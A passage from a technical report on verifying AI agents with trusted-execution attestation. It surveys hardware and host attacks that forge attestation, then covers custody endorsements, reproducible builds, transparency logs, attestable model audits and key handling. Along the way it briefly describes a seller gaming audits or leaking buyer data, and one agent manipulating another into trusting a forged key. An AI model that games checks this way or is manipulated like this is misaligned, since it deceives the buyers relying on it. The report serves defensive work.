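| Battering RAM (2025) | Under €50, brief access | Intel SGX and AMD SEV-SNP on DDR4 | Read and write access to SGX-protected memory, which puts attestation keys at risk |
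| TEE.fail (2025) | Under $1,000, 15 minutes or less | Intel SGX and TDX and AMD SEV-SNP on DDR5, the current type, and indirectly Nvidia's confidential GPUs | A signing key, with which they forged TDX evidence at Intel's highest trust level |
| DDRop (2026) | $159 in parts, minutes to install | Intel SGX and TDX and AMD SEV-SNP on DDR5 | A valid TDX report with a false launch measurement |

The WireTap researchers told The Hacker News (2025), a security news site, that the stolen keys would let any hacker pose as genuine SGX hardware while running code without its protection. They used forged evidence to join the test network of Secret Network, a blockchain that keeps its data private, and received a secret that the network gives only to machines it trusts.

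KU Leuven, the Belgian university that did much of the work on Battering RAM, puts the cost of that attack at 50 euros. Sources differ on how long TEE.fail takes. *Physical integrity* gives about 15 minutes, while a press report quoted in Schneier on Security's *New Attacks Against Secure Enclaves* (2025) describes a three-minute attack. Either time is short enough for someone who owns the server to carry out the attack.

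*TEE.fail*, by Chuang, Seto and colleagues, has the most direct bearing on AI agents. The team ran a web interface for a language model with no TEE protection and still passed Nvidia's attestation by presenting GPU evidence from a different computer as their own. A seller could run an unapproved model in the same way while passing all the buyer's checks. The team also extracted a signing key from a program inside a confidential virtual machine on AMD's recent Zen 5 processors.

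*DDRop* (De Meulemeester, Gloor and colleagues, 2026) demonstrates an attack on TDX servers that doesn't require stealing a key. The attacker starts a virtual machine and makes the platform report the measurement of a legitimate one, so a genuine chip produces a valid signature on a false measurement. The attacker needs control of the server's software and brief, one-time physical access to the hardware, and a seller with its own servers has both. The effects on AMD's processors are more limited, according to SC Media's *DDRop attack bypasses Intel and AMD confidential computing defenses*.

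Intel and AMD both classify physical attacks as out of scope. Intel did not add WireTap and Battering RAM to the public list of vulnerabilities because, it said, it had stated the limits of its memory encryption in 2021. A technical paper from Intel (2026) repeats that TDX and SGX give partial confidentiality against a physical attacker. They don't prevent the replay of old data, and in the default mode they don't protect the data's integrity either. Chuang and colleagues explain that Intel dropped earlier protections when it raised the amount of memory SGX can encrypt from 512 megabytes to a terabyte.

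The makers' position is consistent, but it does not fit how many people use their products. Chuang and colleagues observe that server TEEs rely on the operator for physical security, while many applications use them precisely to avoid trusting the operator. The buyer has this problem whenever the seller owns the servers.

No fix is available for processors already in use. Intel has said that a microcode update cannot change the memory encryption, and AMD plans no firmware update. Some newer Intel processors have an optional integrity mode, which Intel recommends as extra protection against attacks like Battering RAM, but De Meulemeester and colleagues forged a launch measurement with that mode switched on. Tom's Hardware's *Intel to phase out SGX after Xeon Diamond Rapids* reports that Intel announced better attestation for TDX in October 2026 but gave no date for it.

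### Attacks through the host's software

In 2026 researchers also defeated SEV-SNP using only control of the host's software or firmware, which any operator has.

- StackWarp, from January, lets a malicious host run its own code inside a confidential virtual machine. The Hacker News' *New StackWarp Hardware Flaw Breaks AMD SEV-SNP Protections on Zen 1–5 CPUs* (2026) reports that AMD had already released microcode updates in 2025.
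- Fabricked, from April, lets a host forge attestation reports. It worked every time in the researchers' tests, and AMD has issued firmware updates, according to Tom's Hardware's *Researchers attack AMD's Infinity Fabric to bypass hardware security protections with 'Fabricked'*.
- *Insecure Despite Proven Updated* (2026) describes how its authors extracted, by software alone, the seed from which AMD's Milan processors derive their attestation keys.
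- Mior also lets a host read and change protected memory and forge valid reports, as XCA's *Mior* (2026) explains. The Hacker News' *New Mior and Skyfall Attacks Let Rogue Cloud Hosts Steal Secrets* (2026) covers it together with Skyfall, another attack that exposes data in these virtual machines.

The buyer is partly protected against flaws that AMD has fixed, because the evidence includes the platform's security version and a verifier can reject a server that lacks the updates. This protection fails if an attacker has extracted the seed, because the attacker can then sign as though the chip were fully patched. In all these cases, the buyer is safer if whoever controls the server has no interest in helping the seller.

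### Proving who has custody

Ordinary attestation does not identify who physically controls a machine. The Ritual engineer gives the example of Google's published firmware. Anyone can run it on a TDX server in a basement and produce evidence that looks exactly like evidence from a Google data centre, because no Google signature ties the hardware to Google. (The essay mentions reports that Google was preparing one.) The usual reply to the physical attacks is therefore a custody endorsement, a signed statement of which organisation physically controls a given machine.

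*TEE Anchor* (Sakurai, 2026) describes a simple design that works on Intel, AMD and Arm processors and relies on an identifier unique to each processor. Sakurai works at Acompany, a Japanese company with a confidential-computing laboratory.

1. The organisation that has the machine takes the processor's evidence or certificate, checks the chip maker's signature and reads the identifier.
2. It issues a certificate that contains this identifier and leads up to the organisation's own root certificate.
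3. Later, the buyer's verifier carries out ordinary attestation and reads the identifier from the evidence or the chip maker's certificate.
4. The verifier checks the organisation's certificate and accepts the machine only if the two identifiers match.

Let *c*(*E*) be the processor identifier for evidence *E*, and let *M*ₒ be the set of identifiers that organisation *O* has certified. The verifier accepts *E* if the ordinary checks pass and *c*(*E*) ∈ *M*ₒ.

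This works even against a seller who has extracted a key from its own server. The seller can forge any measurement, but the chip maker's certificate ties the extracted key to the processor it came from. That processor is not in *M*ₒ, so the verifier rejects the evidence. The same reasoning applies to DDRop, since a false measurement from the seller's own server still comes with that server's identifier.

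The extra check is fast. Sakurai found that it took about 5.2 milliseconds on TDX, adding 36% to the ordinary verification time. On SGX it took 5.5 milliseconds but added only 4.5%, because ordinary verification there included a call to Microsoft's remote verifier. Both times are averages of at least 200 runs. Verification on AMD and Arm took less than 10 milliseconds, although the Arm test used an emulator because no production hardware existed yet.

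Other custody schemes differ mainly in who can issue the endorsement.

A cloud company registered with AMD can request a **Versioned Loaded Endorsement Key (VLEK)** for one of its servers, which then signs evidence with that key instead of the chip's own. AMD's certificate for the key names the cloud company. Sakurai interprets AMD's documentation to mean that only cloud companies can use the scheme.

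**Intel's Platform Ownership Endorsements** (POE) resemble TEE Anchor but cover only Intel's chips. *A CoRIM Profile for Intel Platform Ownership Endorsements (POE)* (Bronk, Zmijewski and Beaney, 2026) defines the endorsement as a signed statement that a machine with a given identifier belongs to a named owner. Intel has released tools that create and evaluate these endorsements. An endorsement lasts five years by default, which is long for a statement about where a machine is, and Bronk and colleagues recommend shorter periods.

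*Proof of Cloud* (Rezabek, Mahhouk and colleagues, 2025) proposes **Data Center Execution Assurance**, which uses a TPM as well as the TEE. The TEE's evidence authenticates a key in a virtual TPM on the host, and the cloud company certifies that TPM. Sakurai cites delays of about 300 milliseconds for a virtual TPM and 550 for a physical one, and notes that flaws in the TPM can also make the check fail.

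**The Proof of Cloud Alliance**, which shares its name with that paper, keeps a signed registry of processors and their locations. Members can visit a machine before the alliance adds it by majority vote. The registry is useful when a hosting company won't sign anything itself, but adding processors is slow because somebody has to verify each one. In early 2026, human witnesses were the only part of the plan in operation.

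AWS and Azure already provide a form of custody endorsement. A Nitro document can only come from AWS, and the certificates for Azure's virtual TPMs show that a machine runs in Azure. Blockchain networks changed their admission rules quickly after the 2025 attacks. *Physical integrity* found that every network that published a response either already had controls beyond attestation or added them.

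### Whether the custodian is independent

A custody endorsement protects the buyer only if the custodian is independent of the developer. Any organisation can issue TEE Anchor certificates, so the seller can create its own root certificate and certify the servers in its own building. The identifiers will match and the statement will be true, but the buyer will learn only that the seller physically controls the machine, and with that control the seller could forge the rest of the evidence.

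The buyer's agent therefore needs a list, drawn up before the exchange, of the organisations whose endorsements it accepts. With Intel's scheme, it must check both the signer of an endorsement and the owner named in it, because the two may differ. Bronk and colleagues leave this comparison to the relying party and warn that an endorsement is only as trustworthy as its signer.

An independent custodian can still fail. Sakurai's threat model excludes attackers who can reach the organisation's own machines, but De Meulemeester and colleagues point out that technicians with access to the racks, people who tamper with hardware in transit, and authorities who compel access might do so. Large data centres make physical attacks difficult. Google's have armed guards, biometric locks and six layers of physical access control, and an attack there would probably involve several people, any of whom might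 reveal it. A small hosting company that depends on the developer for most of its income offers much less assurance.

Second-hand hardware is another weak point. If the seller extracts a server's key and then sells the server to a cloud company, the company may certify a processor whose key the seller still has. On Intel machines, the new owner can prevent this by resetting the platform's identity before using the server.

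The company that has custody of the hardware may not control the software running on it. A seller that rents a whole physical server may run its own hypervisor on it. The hosting company can truthfully vouch for its custody of the server, and the seller can't attach anything to the memory, but the seller may still be able to use an attack such as StackWarp. The buyer should ask who runs the host software as well as who has physical access to the server.

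The hardest case is a developer that is also the cloud company, such as Amazon if it ran the seller's agent on AWS. With Nitro, the developer would be signing evidence about itself. TDX or SEV-SNP would involve a separate chip maker and make secret changes harder, but the developer would still have physical possession of the hardware. Attestation can catch mistakes and lone insiders at such a company, but it cannot rule out deception by the company itself.

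| Situation | Who could falsify the evidence | What the buyer should require | If the seller can't provide it |
|---|---|---|---|
| The developer rents from a large cloud | The cloud company or the chip maker | Attestation with the cloud's custody endorsement, a verifier that the buyer chooses, and host software that the developer does not control | Treat the machine's location as unknown and withhold the order data |
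| The developer owns the servers | The developer, for less than $1,000 | Custody by an independent data-centre company that keeps the developer away from the hardware and runs the host software | Treat the evidence as the developer's word, whoever made the chip |
| The developer is the cloud | The developer, which on Nitro also signs the evidence | The guardrail and surrounding software on another company's machines, with that company's endorsement | Decide on the strength of the contract and the company's reputation, and use attestation only to catch mistakes and lone insiders |

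## Finding out which measurement to expect

Once the evidence passes every check on hardware and custody, the buyer's agent has a genuine 96-digit hash but doesn't know which program it belongs to. The seller could supply a reference value, but a dishonest one would supply the hash of whatever it is running, and the two would match. Imamura (2026), in *Attestable Audit*, observes that the buyer would then know only that "something with this digest is running inside the TEE".

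The buyer's alternatives depend on what the seller publishes. If the seller publishes its source code, the buyer can rebuild the program and compute the hash. If it publishes only the finished program, the buyer can hash that file and have experts examine it. If it publishes neither, an auditor can test the private code or weights inside a TEE, which signs the result.

### Rebuilding published code

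A build turns source code into the file that a machine runs. According to Reproducible Builds' *Definitions*, a build is reproducible if anyone with the same source code, build environment and instructions can make a bit-by-bit identical copy. If the seller's gateway meets this definition, the buyer can derive the reference value itself:

1. Download the source code of the exact version that the seller names, and read it or find someone who has.
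2. Recreate the build environment, with the same compiler, the same settings and the same version of every outside library.
3. Run the build instructions.
4. Run the platform's measurement tool on the resulting file to obtain *m*\*.
5. Give *m*\* to the buyer's agent, which compares it with the measurement in the seller's evidence.

The buyer has to do this only once for each version and can share the work. OpenSSF's *Reproducible Build* describes how several independent parties can rebuild the same release and treat any deviation from their common result as suspect. The same method works for the public guardrail program that Jin and colleagues built.

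If two agents check each other and each program must contain the other's reference value, neither program can be finished first, because adding a hash to one changes the hash that the other must contain. *Bootstrapping Mutual Attestation with Kleene's Second Recursion Theorem* (2026) avoids this by having each program reconstruct the other's source code at run time, rebuild it and compute the hash. The method fails if the rebuilt program differs in any byte that the measurement covers.

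Few builds are that exact. *They don't care about this* (Wilde, Gutfleisch and colleagues, 2026) examined 115 TEE applications. Of these, 88 lacked public source code, a public reference value, or both, so outsiders could not attempt the comparison. The team tried to rebuild the other 27 and reproduced the measurements of ten, three of them only after the developers supplied unpublished details. About a quarter of the 115 were academic prototypes, none of which were reproducible, but excluding them raises the rate to only 12%.

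The causes are mostly mundane. *Reproducible Builds and Insights from an Independent Verifier for Arch Linux* (2025) sorts 422 documented problems by cause. *Does Functional Package Management Enable Reproducible Builds at Scale?* (2025) looks for causes in software built with Nix, a tool that fixes the version of every dependency. The table combines their findings with cases from Wilde and colleagues.

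| What differs | Example | Remedy |
|---|---|---|
| Time of the build | Build tools write the date into the file (127 of the 422 problems) | Set a fixed date for the build |
| Folder in which the build ran | Microsoft's CCF framework matched only after its developers disclosed the path (paths caused 68 of the 422) | Publish the path or keep it out of the file |
| Details of the build machine | The file contains the machine's name or its number of processor cores | Build in a standard environment |
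| Undisclosed dependencies | Gramine, a tool for running programs in SGX, matched only on a different operating system from the one in its documentation | Identify every dependency by its hash |
| Secrets and fresh keys | MongoDB-SGX, a database, generates a new certificate during each build | Load secrets after attestation |

Developers can fix the first four by documenting or standardising the build, but the last requires changing the design, because no outsider can reproduce a program that contains a secret. For example, Secret Network, the blockchain that the WireTap researchers joined with forged evidence, signs its SGX program with an undisclosed key. Its users can read the source code but can't confirm that the running program came from it. The network's newer version for AMD processors is reproducible.

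Tools that fix dependencies in advance seem to help make builds reproducible. In the sample that Wilde and colleagues studied, three of the seven non-academic projects built with Nix or similar tools were reproducible, compared with three of the 57 whose build system the team could not identify. These numbers are small, but reproducibility is possible at scale. By November 2023, outsiders could reproduce 95.2% of the packages in the main release of the Debian operating system. Most TEE developers have not tried to make their builds reproducible, and only one of the 12 whom the team interviewed treated reproducibility as a priority.

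### Signed build provenance

If the seller's build is not reproducible, the buyer can ask for signed build provenance, a statement that gives the hash of the finished file, the repository and exact version of the source code, the build settings and the identity of the build service. Supply-chain Levels for Software Artifacts (SLSA), an industry framework, defines a common format for these statements. A TRACE record also has a field for build provenance.

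SLSA's levels indicate how hard the statement is to forge. At Build Level 1, the statement only has to exist, so the seller could write it by hand. At Level 2, a hosted build service generates and signs it. At Level 3, the service also isolates builds from one another and keeps its signing key away from the build instructions, which the seller controls. The buyer should therefore ask for Level 3. The buyer also needs either the finished file or a measurement in the statement itself, because a file's hash usually differs from the measurement a TEE reports after loading it.

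With provenance, the buyer has to trust the build service. An attestable build reduces the trust needed by running the build inside a TEE, which signs the hashes of the source code and the result. *Kettle* (2026) explains that a reproducible build requires the least trust but the verifier has to reproduce the result exactly, while an attestable build saves the verifier that work and relies on the TEE's hardware.

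The buyer then needs a reference value for the build program. In *Kettle*, that program has a reproducible build, so a verifier can rebuild it from public source code and add its measurement to an approved list. The verifier can then accept other programs built with it, even if their own builds are not reproducible.

### Transparency logs

A seller that updates its gateway every week produces a new reference value every week. If the buyer accepts any value that the seller signs, the seller could sign a special build that copies this buyer's target prices to a competitor, and nobody else would see it. A transparency log, which is a public list from which nobody can remove an entry unnoticed, makes such a build visible. *Certificate Transparency Version 2.0* (Laurie, Messeri and Stradling) specifies one for website certificates. The same structure works for measurements if the buyer's agent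 rejects any measurement that is not in the log.

The agent doesn't have to download the whole log, because the entries form a Merkle tree. The log hashes each entry, then keeps hashing the results in pairs until a single hash, the root, remains. The log's operator signs the root.

Suppose the log has four entries with hashes *L*₀ to *L*₃, and the seller's measurement is the third entry. The seller sends an inclusion proof consisting of *L*₃ and *N*₀₁, the hash of the first pair. The buyer's agent does the rest:

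1. It computes *L*₂ from its own copy of the entry.
2. It computes *N*₂₃ = Hash(*L*₂, *L*₃).
3. It computes Hash(*N*₀₁, *N*₂₃) and checks that the result equals the signed root.

A seller whose entry was not in the log would have to find other inputs that produce the same root, and nobody knows a feasible way to do that with SHA-256. The proof contains one hash for each level of the tree, so a log of a million entries requires at most 20 hashes (2²⁰ is 1,048,576). Each SHA-256 hash is 32 bytes, so the proof is at most 640 bytes. Doubling the size of the log adds 32 bytes.

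A dishonest operator could keep two logs and show the buyer one that nobody else sees. Independent parties can prevent this by comparing signed roots and checking that each new version of the log still contains the previous one. In the IETF draft standard *Merkle Tree Certificates* (2026), parties that check a log add their own signatures to the operator's. The buyer's agent could similarly require several such signatures.

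Several systems already use logs for software. Sigstore, an open-source signing service, records signatures in a public log called Rekor. Cohere publishes the expected measurements for Model Vault Encrypted as signed releases, and on the AMD route the customer's proxy installs a release only after verifying its Sigstore signature. GitHub stores the releases and could withhold one, but it could not alter one unnoticed. *An Architecture for Trustworthy and Transparent Digital Supply Chains* (Birkholz, Delignat-Lavaud and colleagues, 2026), an IETF standard known as SCITT, extends the idea to any signed statement about a product. The issuer registers the statement with a log and gets a receipt that it can show to a customer.

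Apple's Private Cloud Compute handles AI requests too large for an iPhone. Apple announced in 2024 that it would log the measurement of every production release and publish the software images for researchers to examine. The phone encrypts a request only to servers whose attested measurement is in the log. To target one user with a special build, Apple would have to log that build's measurement too, and researchers could question the unexplained entry.

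But the log can contain a malicious build. If the seller logs the build that copies prices, its inclusion proof will be as valid as any other. The log only makes the build discoverable, so the protection depends on somebody checking, and a small seller's entries may go unchecked. Even somebody who is watching the log may notice the build only after the order data has been sent. The buyer can reduce this risk by accepting only entries that a reviewer it trusts has already examined.

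### Testing private weights

A seller that has trained its own model may refuse to publish the weights, and a buyer can learn nothing about the model from a hash of a file that nobody else has. *Attestable Audits* (Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues, 2025) describes a way to test such a model and later confirm that the same model is answering. The auditor never sees the weights, and the developer never sees the test questions, which it could otherwise train the model to answer.

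The protocol has three steps, each in a fresh TEE running public code. The parties check the TEE's evidence before encrypting their files with the public key it contains.

1. *Prepare.* This step is optional. The developer loads the full model *M*. The TEE quantises it, which means storing each weight with fewer bits to save memory, and signs the hashes of *M* and the smaller model *M*_q.
2. *Audit.* The developer loads *M*_q, and the auditor loads its test program and questions. The TEE runs the test in a sandbox and obtains a single result, *R*. It signs evidence that ties *R* to the hashes of the model and the test, and publishes the evidence in a transparency log.
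3. *Inference.* A new TEE downloads this evidence, and the developer loads the model again. If the model's hash differs from the one in the evidence, the TEE stops. Otherwise it answers the user's encrypted prompt and signs evidence that ties together the model, the prompt, the answer and *R*.

The pseudocode in the paper omits *R* from the signed data in the audit step. A working implementation has to include it, because otherwise the host could publish a different score.

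Schnabl and colleagues built a prototype on AWS Nitro Enclaves with Meta's open-weight Llama 3.1 8B model. They ran 500 prompts from each of three benchmarks: MMLU (multiple-choice questions), XSum (summarisation) and ToxicChat (whether users can provoke toxic replies). Nitro Enclaves can't use GPUs and have limited memory, so the team quantised the weights to 4 bits and ran the model on a CPU.

| | Enclave, 4-bit model | GPU without a TEE, 16-bit model |
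|---|---|---|
| MMLU accuracy | 51.4% | 58.9% |
| Similarity to reference summaries (XSum) | 0.47 | 0.58 |
| Toxic replies (ToxicChat) | 2.4% | 2.6% |
| Tokens (word fragments) per second | 1.84 | 202 |
| Cost per 100,000 tokens | $5.80 | $0.12 |

The enclave was about 110 times slower than the GPU and cost 48 times as much per token. Schnabl and colleagues give the extra cost as 21.7 times, but this figure compares the GPU with an ordinary processor outside an enclave. Running inside the enclave roughly doubled that cost. Schnabl and colleagues expect a version on confidential GPUs to reduce the total to as little as five times.

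If the seller audits the quantised model *M*_q but answers customers with *M*, the evidence shows that *M*_q was derived from *M* but not that the two behave alike, and the prototype's lower scores are a reason for caution. The buyer must also trust AWS. The parties could repeat the audit on several kinds of TEE so that no single vendor could falsify the result, but then a break in any one of them could leak the weights and the questions.

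### Accepting a property instead of a hash

Attestable Audits is an example of property attestation, in which the verifier accepts any system that has a certified property. The buyer accepts weights if a valid certificate ties their hash to a test the buyer requires and a result that meets the threshold. The certificate replaces the public reference value.

*Laminator* (Duddu, Järvinen and colleagues, 2024) is an early version for small classifiers inside Intel SGX. A measured script calculates a model's accuracy, fairness or robustness, or confirms which data the developer used to train it. The verifier has a list of which scripts may certify which properties. Somebody also has to vouch for the test data, since a developer could choose easy questions. Hashing and signing added less than 0.35% to the time for an accuracy test, but the largest model was only 59 megabytes.

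*PAL\*M* (Chantasantitam, Caulfield and colleagues, 2026) extended the method to large language models on Intel TDX and an Nvidia H100. The complete MMLU test on Llama 3.1 took about eight minutes, including about 12 seconds for PAL\*M's own work. This greatly weakens the objection that such audits are too slow, although the 12 seconds don't include any slowdown from TDX itself. Certifying a single answer is less efficient, because the system has to hash 15 gigabytes of weights. With certification, one prompt took 43 seconds instead of 15, but a session of 50 prompts took 256 seconds instead of 227.

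Training and test data may be too large for protected memory, so a dishonest host could alter a file on disk after the TEE has hashed it. PAL\*M hashes each record as it reads it. Training programs read records in random order, which would change an ordinary running hash. PAL\*M instead turns each record and its position *i* into a large number *h*(*dᵢ*, *i*) and multiplies these numbers modulo a 2,048-bit prime. The product is the same whatever order the records are read in, but it changes if the host alters a record or swaps the positions of two records. This takes about 2.5 milliseconds per record.

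### Testing private programs

The seller may also want to keep its surrounding software secret. Imamura combines an attestable build with an attestable audit, in which public tools examine the private source code inside a TEE. The buyer receives two certificates and compares their contents with the measurement *m* from the running agent:

- the build certificate contains the hash of the source code, the hash of the build settings and the measurement *m*_B of the finished program
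- the audit certificate contains the same two hashes, the audit's configuration and its verdict.

If the source and settings hashes match across the certificates and *m*_B = *m*, the running program came from the code that the tools examined. The tools could, for example, check whether order data can reach an outside address. The seller discloses only hashes, the configuration and the verdict. The hash of a short file may reveal too much, since a buyer could hash every likely version of a two-line policy until one matched.

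Imamura's prototype runs the security scanner Bandit on a Python script inside SGX and signs the result, but omits the build and the comparison with a running program. Because of physical attacks such as TEE.fail, Imamura recommends that a neutral company host the TEEs that issue the certificates.

### What remains for the auditor to judge

An attested audit ties a result to an exact system and an exact test, but someone still has to decide whether the test is any good. A model that scores well on MMLU, for example, may still disclose a buyer's target prices when asked. A formal proof can establish that a program never sends order data to an unlisted address, provided its assumptions hold. Fuzzing, which feeds a program large numbers of random inputs, shows only that nothing went wrong during that run. Duddu and colleagues similarly note that an attestation of training can confirm that a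 developer used a privacy-protecting method, but not that the developer implemented it correctly.

The seller also chooses which certificates to show, so it could run 20 audits and present the one that its agent passed. In Imamura's design, the audit's configuration is public, so a dishonest seller could keep adjusting its code until the scanner found nothing. Keeping the questions secret, as Schnabl and colleagues do, makes this harder, but the buyer then has to trust the auditor's choice of questions. In either case, the buyer should specify the required audit in advance.

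Illinois's SB 315 will require large frontier developers to undergo annual independent audits from 2028, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster in *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (July 2026). A developer may change its system after an audit, so the audit report alone does not show which system is answering a customer. The auditor also needs to record the hashes of the model and software it examined.

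## Obtaining and holding the keys

The hardware report, the custody certificate and the audit certificate are all signed, and the buyer's agent needs the right public key to check each signature. If it accepts a key from the wrong party, it will also accept that party's forgeries. Five kinds of key matter here.

| Key | Who creates it | Where the private half stays | How a stranger gets the public half |
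|---|---|---|---|
| Maker's root key | The chip maker, or AWS for Nitro | With the maker | From the maker's website, before the exchange |
| Machine's attestation key | The chip or platform | In the processor's protected firmware or software, or in AWS's Nitro system | In a certificate that leads up to the maker's root |
| Verifier's signing key | Whoever runs the verifier | On the verifier's servers, preferably in a TEE or dedicated key-storage hardware | From the buyer's own settings or a list the buyer trusts |
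| Auditor's key | The auditor | In the auditor's key-storage hardware | From the buyer's own settings or a list the buyer trusts |
| Agent's own key | The measured program | Inside the TEE | In the attestation evidence |

The verifier uses its key to sign attestation results, and the auditor uses its key to sign statements about what it examined. In the audits that Schnabl and colleagues designed, the TEE signs the score, so the auditor only has to sign the hash of its test program to show whose test it was.

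One company may do several of these jobs. *Composing Application-Layer Action Evidence with Remote Attestation Procedures* (Sokolov, 2026), an IETF draft about signed records of agents' actions, requires such a company to identify which function, key and policy produced each statement. Separate keys also limit the damage from theft, because someone who steals the company's key for verdicts should not be able to issue custody certificates with it.

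### From AMD's root key to the seller's evidence

Suppose the seller's gateway runs on one of AMD's Milan server processors. AMD's *Versioned Chip Endorsement Key (VCEK) Certificate and KDS Interface Specification* (2025) sets out the chain:

1. The AMD Root Key (ARK) signs its own certificate, which lasts 25 years. The buyer has this certificate before the exchange begins.
2. The ARK signs a certificate for an intermediate key, the AMD SEV Key (ASK), which also lasts 25 years. AMD keeps the ARK offline and the ASK online, according to documentation on docs.rs.
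3. The ASK signs a certificate for the chip's own key, the Versioned Chip Endorsement Key (VCEK). This certificate lasts seven years and contains the chip's hardware identifier and the version numbers of its firmware.
4. The chip signs the attestation report with the VCEK. The report contains the launch measurement and the hash that the gateway supplied.

AMD runs a public download service for the certificates. Anyone who knows the product name can fetch the first two. To fetch the third, the buyer's verifier needs the hardware identifier and firmware versions, which it can read in the report. The service has no function for listing chips, as an IETF wiki page notes. The seller can also send the certificates with the evidence, because altering them would invalidate their signatures.

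The chip derives its VCEK from its own secrets and its firmware version. According to enclaive, a confidential-computing company, the chip can compute the key for its current version or an earlier one, but not for a later one. A server without a security update therefore cannot sign as though it had the update, unless somebody has extracted the chip's secrets.

AMD generates each VCEK certificate on request, without involving the chip, so it must be able to work out the chip's public key for whichever firmware versions the request names. On Milan, the four version numbers allow 2²⁹ combinations (about 537 million), too many for AMD to have plausibly recorded every key for every chip at the factory. AMD has therefore almost certainly kept secrets from which it can derive the keys, which makes the worry about legal compulsion more realistic.

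Intel's chain has an extra program, the Quoting Enclave. Intel's *Infrastructure Setup* explains that TDX hardware produces a report, and the Quoting Enclave checks that the report came from the same machine and signs it. The server's owner first has to register the machine with Intel. In direct registration, the machine encrypts its platform keys for Intel's registration service, and Intel receives and stores them. The resulting certificate has its CachedKeys attribute set to "true", so a buyer worried about legal compulsion can see that Intel has the keys.

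A Nitro signing certificate expires three hours after AWS issues it, according to Gonzalez in *Validating attestation documents produced by AWS Nitro Enclaves*. A stolen Nitro signing key would therefore be useful for a much shorter time than a stolen VCEK, provided the verifier checks the certificate's dates.

### The first trust anchor

A Nitro document includes a copy of AWS's root certificate. A verifier must not use this copy as its trust anchor, because a forger could create a root key, sign a whole chain with it and include the matching root certificate. In Gonzalez's sample verifier, the program skips the copy and loads the root from a separate file. (The sample also switches off the date check, so anyone who adapts it has to switch that on again.)

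The same problem arises with every other way of finding keys. Sokolov's draft notes that web discovery and registries can show a verifier where to find a key or service, but "none creates authority without a configured acceptance rule". Engineers call this the bootstrap problem. The verifier has to start with at least one locally configured input, such as a trust anchor, or the address of a signed list and the key for checking it.

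Two agents can use attestation even if their organisations have never dealt with each other. The buyer doesn't need a key from the seller in advance if it already has the root certificate of the seller's chip maker, and few companies make such chips. There are far more auditors and data-centre companies, so the seller's audit certificate may come from a firm the buyer has never heard of. Finding that firm's key in a directory helps only if the buyer had already decided to accept the directory's entries. Otherwise, the buyer's agent should withhold the order data or ask a person. Its language model should not be able to add trust anchors, because the seller's agent might persuade it to add one.

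Buyers have four main ways to set up their anchors.

| Method | What the buyer configures first | What it can then check | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Preloaded vendor roots | A root certificate for each chip maker or cloud | Whether evidence comes from genuine hardware | Gives no help with auditors or most custodians |
| Signed trust list | The list's address and its publisher's root key | The key of anyone on the list | A mistake or theft at the publisher affects every user |
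| Workload-identity federation | The partner organisation's root keys, or a trusted way to fetch them | Which of the partner's programs is calling | The partner vouches for its own programs |
| Public registry | The registry's key and a rule about which entries count | What somebody has registered | An entry may be only the registrant's own claim |

In the trust-list arrangement that Sokolov describes, the relying party checks the list against its local root, then checks the current status, validity and history of the service it wants to use. The arrangement would suit auditors and custodians, since an industry body could examine them once for many buyers.

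Workload-identity federation usually relies on SPIFFE (Secure Production Identity Framework for Everyone), an open standard for giving programs short-lived credentials. An organisation's SPIFFE server checks properties of a program, such as which machine and account it runs on, before issuing a credential. Two organisations federate by agreeing to accept each other's root keys. Otsuka and colleagues consider SPIFFE the most mature option for authenticating agents, but note that it authenticates a container without guaranteeing what the program inside will do next. It also suits partners better than strangers, because the seller's credentials come from a server the seller runs. Without separate hardware evidence, the buyer again has to trust the developer.

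Registries are useful for finding an agent. Under Google's Agent-to-Agent (A2A) protocol, each agent publishes an Agent Card, a file that declares its capabilities and how to authenticate to it. *Who Governs the Machine?* (Kurtz and Krawiecka, 2026) also describes decentralised identifiers, which let an agent prove its identity without a central registration authority. Such an identifier can show that the agent has the same key as last week, but not who wrote the agent or whether its guardrail is running. A buyer could reasonably find the seller through a registry, check its hardware with a preloaded root and look up its auditor on a trust list.

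### Keys that only the approved program can use

If the developer creates the agent's key, it can keep a copy and use it to sign messages from a different agent on an ordinary server. The measured program should therefore create the key inside the TEE and put the public half in the evidence. Other parties can then encrypt data to the enclave and check its signatures, as AWS explains in a document that Rust Digger's *Nitro Enclaves Attestation Process* reproduces. The buyer still has to confirm from the code that the program never exports the private half, and that the key belongs to the connection the buyer is using.

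A key that exists only in a TEE's memory disappears when the TEE stops. That is fine for a single session, but an agent with a long-term identity or an email password has to get its secrets back after a restart. It can do so in two ways.

The first is **sealing**. A processor with a secret *s* derives an encryption key from *s* and the measurement *m* of the program that asks for it:

*K* = KDF(*s*, *m*)

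KDF is a key derivation function, which works much like a hash. The program encrypts its long-term key with *K* and stores the result on an ordinary disk. After a restart, the same program on the same processor derives the same *K* and can decrypt the file. A modified program has a different measurement, so it derives a different *K* and cannot decrypt the file.

The second is a **key service** that releases or uses a key only for code with an approved measurement. Anjuna's *AWS Nitro Cryptographic Attestation* describes this arrangement for AWS's Key Management Service (KMS). An authorised user gives the key a policy that contains the approved measurements. When an enclave asks to use the key, it sends an attestation document. KMS checks the signature and compares the document's measurements with those in the policy.

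A key service works across many machines, so several copies of the agent can use one key. The key then identifies the approved program and not a particular copy of it. Otsuka and colleagues observe that nobody can enforce an agent's uniqueness without tying the agent to hardware, which sealing does.

With both methods, any change to the program changes *m* and locks the new version out of the key. Someone needs the authority to move the key to the new version, and if that person is dishonest, they could move it to a program that leaks order data. With KMS, this could be the seller's own administrator. Seeing the same key as last month is therefore poor evidence that the same guardrail is still running. The buyer should also ask for fresh evidence, or require an independent party to control the key's policy.

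A certificate authority can apply the same condition. Fortanix's *What is the structure of Cert Chain?* describes an authority that issues application certificates only to enclaves that present valid attestation. Ordinary software can then check an enclave's certificate without verifying attestation itself, but the certificates last 90 days, so the attestation check behind a certificate may be nearly three months old.

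### The TEE_HEE experiment

In October 2024, developers from the AI company Nous Research and from Teleport and Flashbots, two groups that work on cryptography and blockchains, tried to give an agent called TEE_HEE sole control of its Ethereum wallet and its account on the social network X. They wanted to rule out the possibility that a person was secretly writing its posts.

The wallet was the easy part, because a program inside an Intel TDX virtual machine generated the private key and never released it. The X account was harder, since the developers had created it and knew its password. The program took it over in three steps:

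1. It received the login for an email account, checked that the account had no recovery options and replaced the password with one it had generated.
2. It logged in to X, set a new password there and changed the linked address to that email account. It then removed any phone number, connected apps and open sessions, each of which could have let the developers back in.
3. Immediately after resetting the password, it obtained signed TDX evidence with the name of the X account in the field that software fills in.

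An outsider could check Intel's signature, rebuild the program from its published source and compare the measurements. The published code wrote the account name into the evidence only after taking over the account, so the name's presence indicated that the program had done so. The virtual machine had no administrator login, so the developers could stop it but not inspect or alter it.

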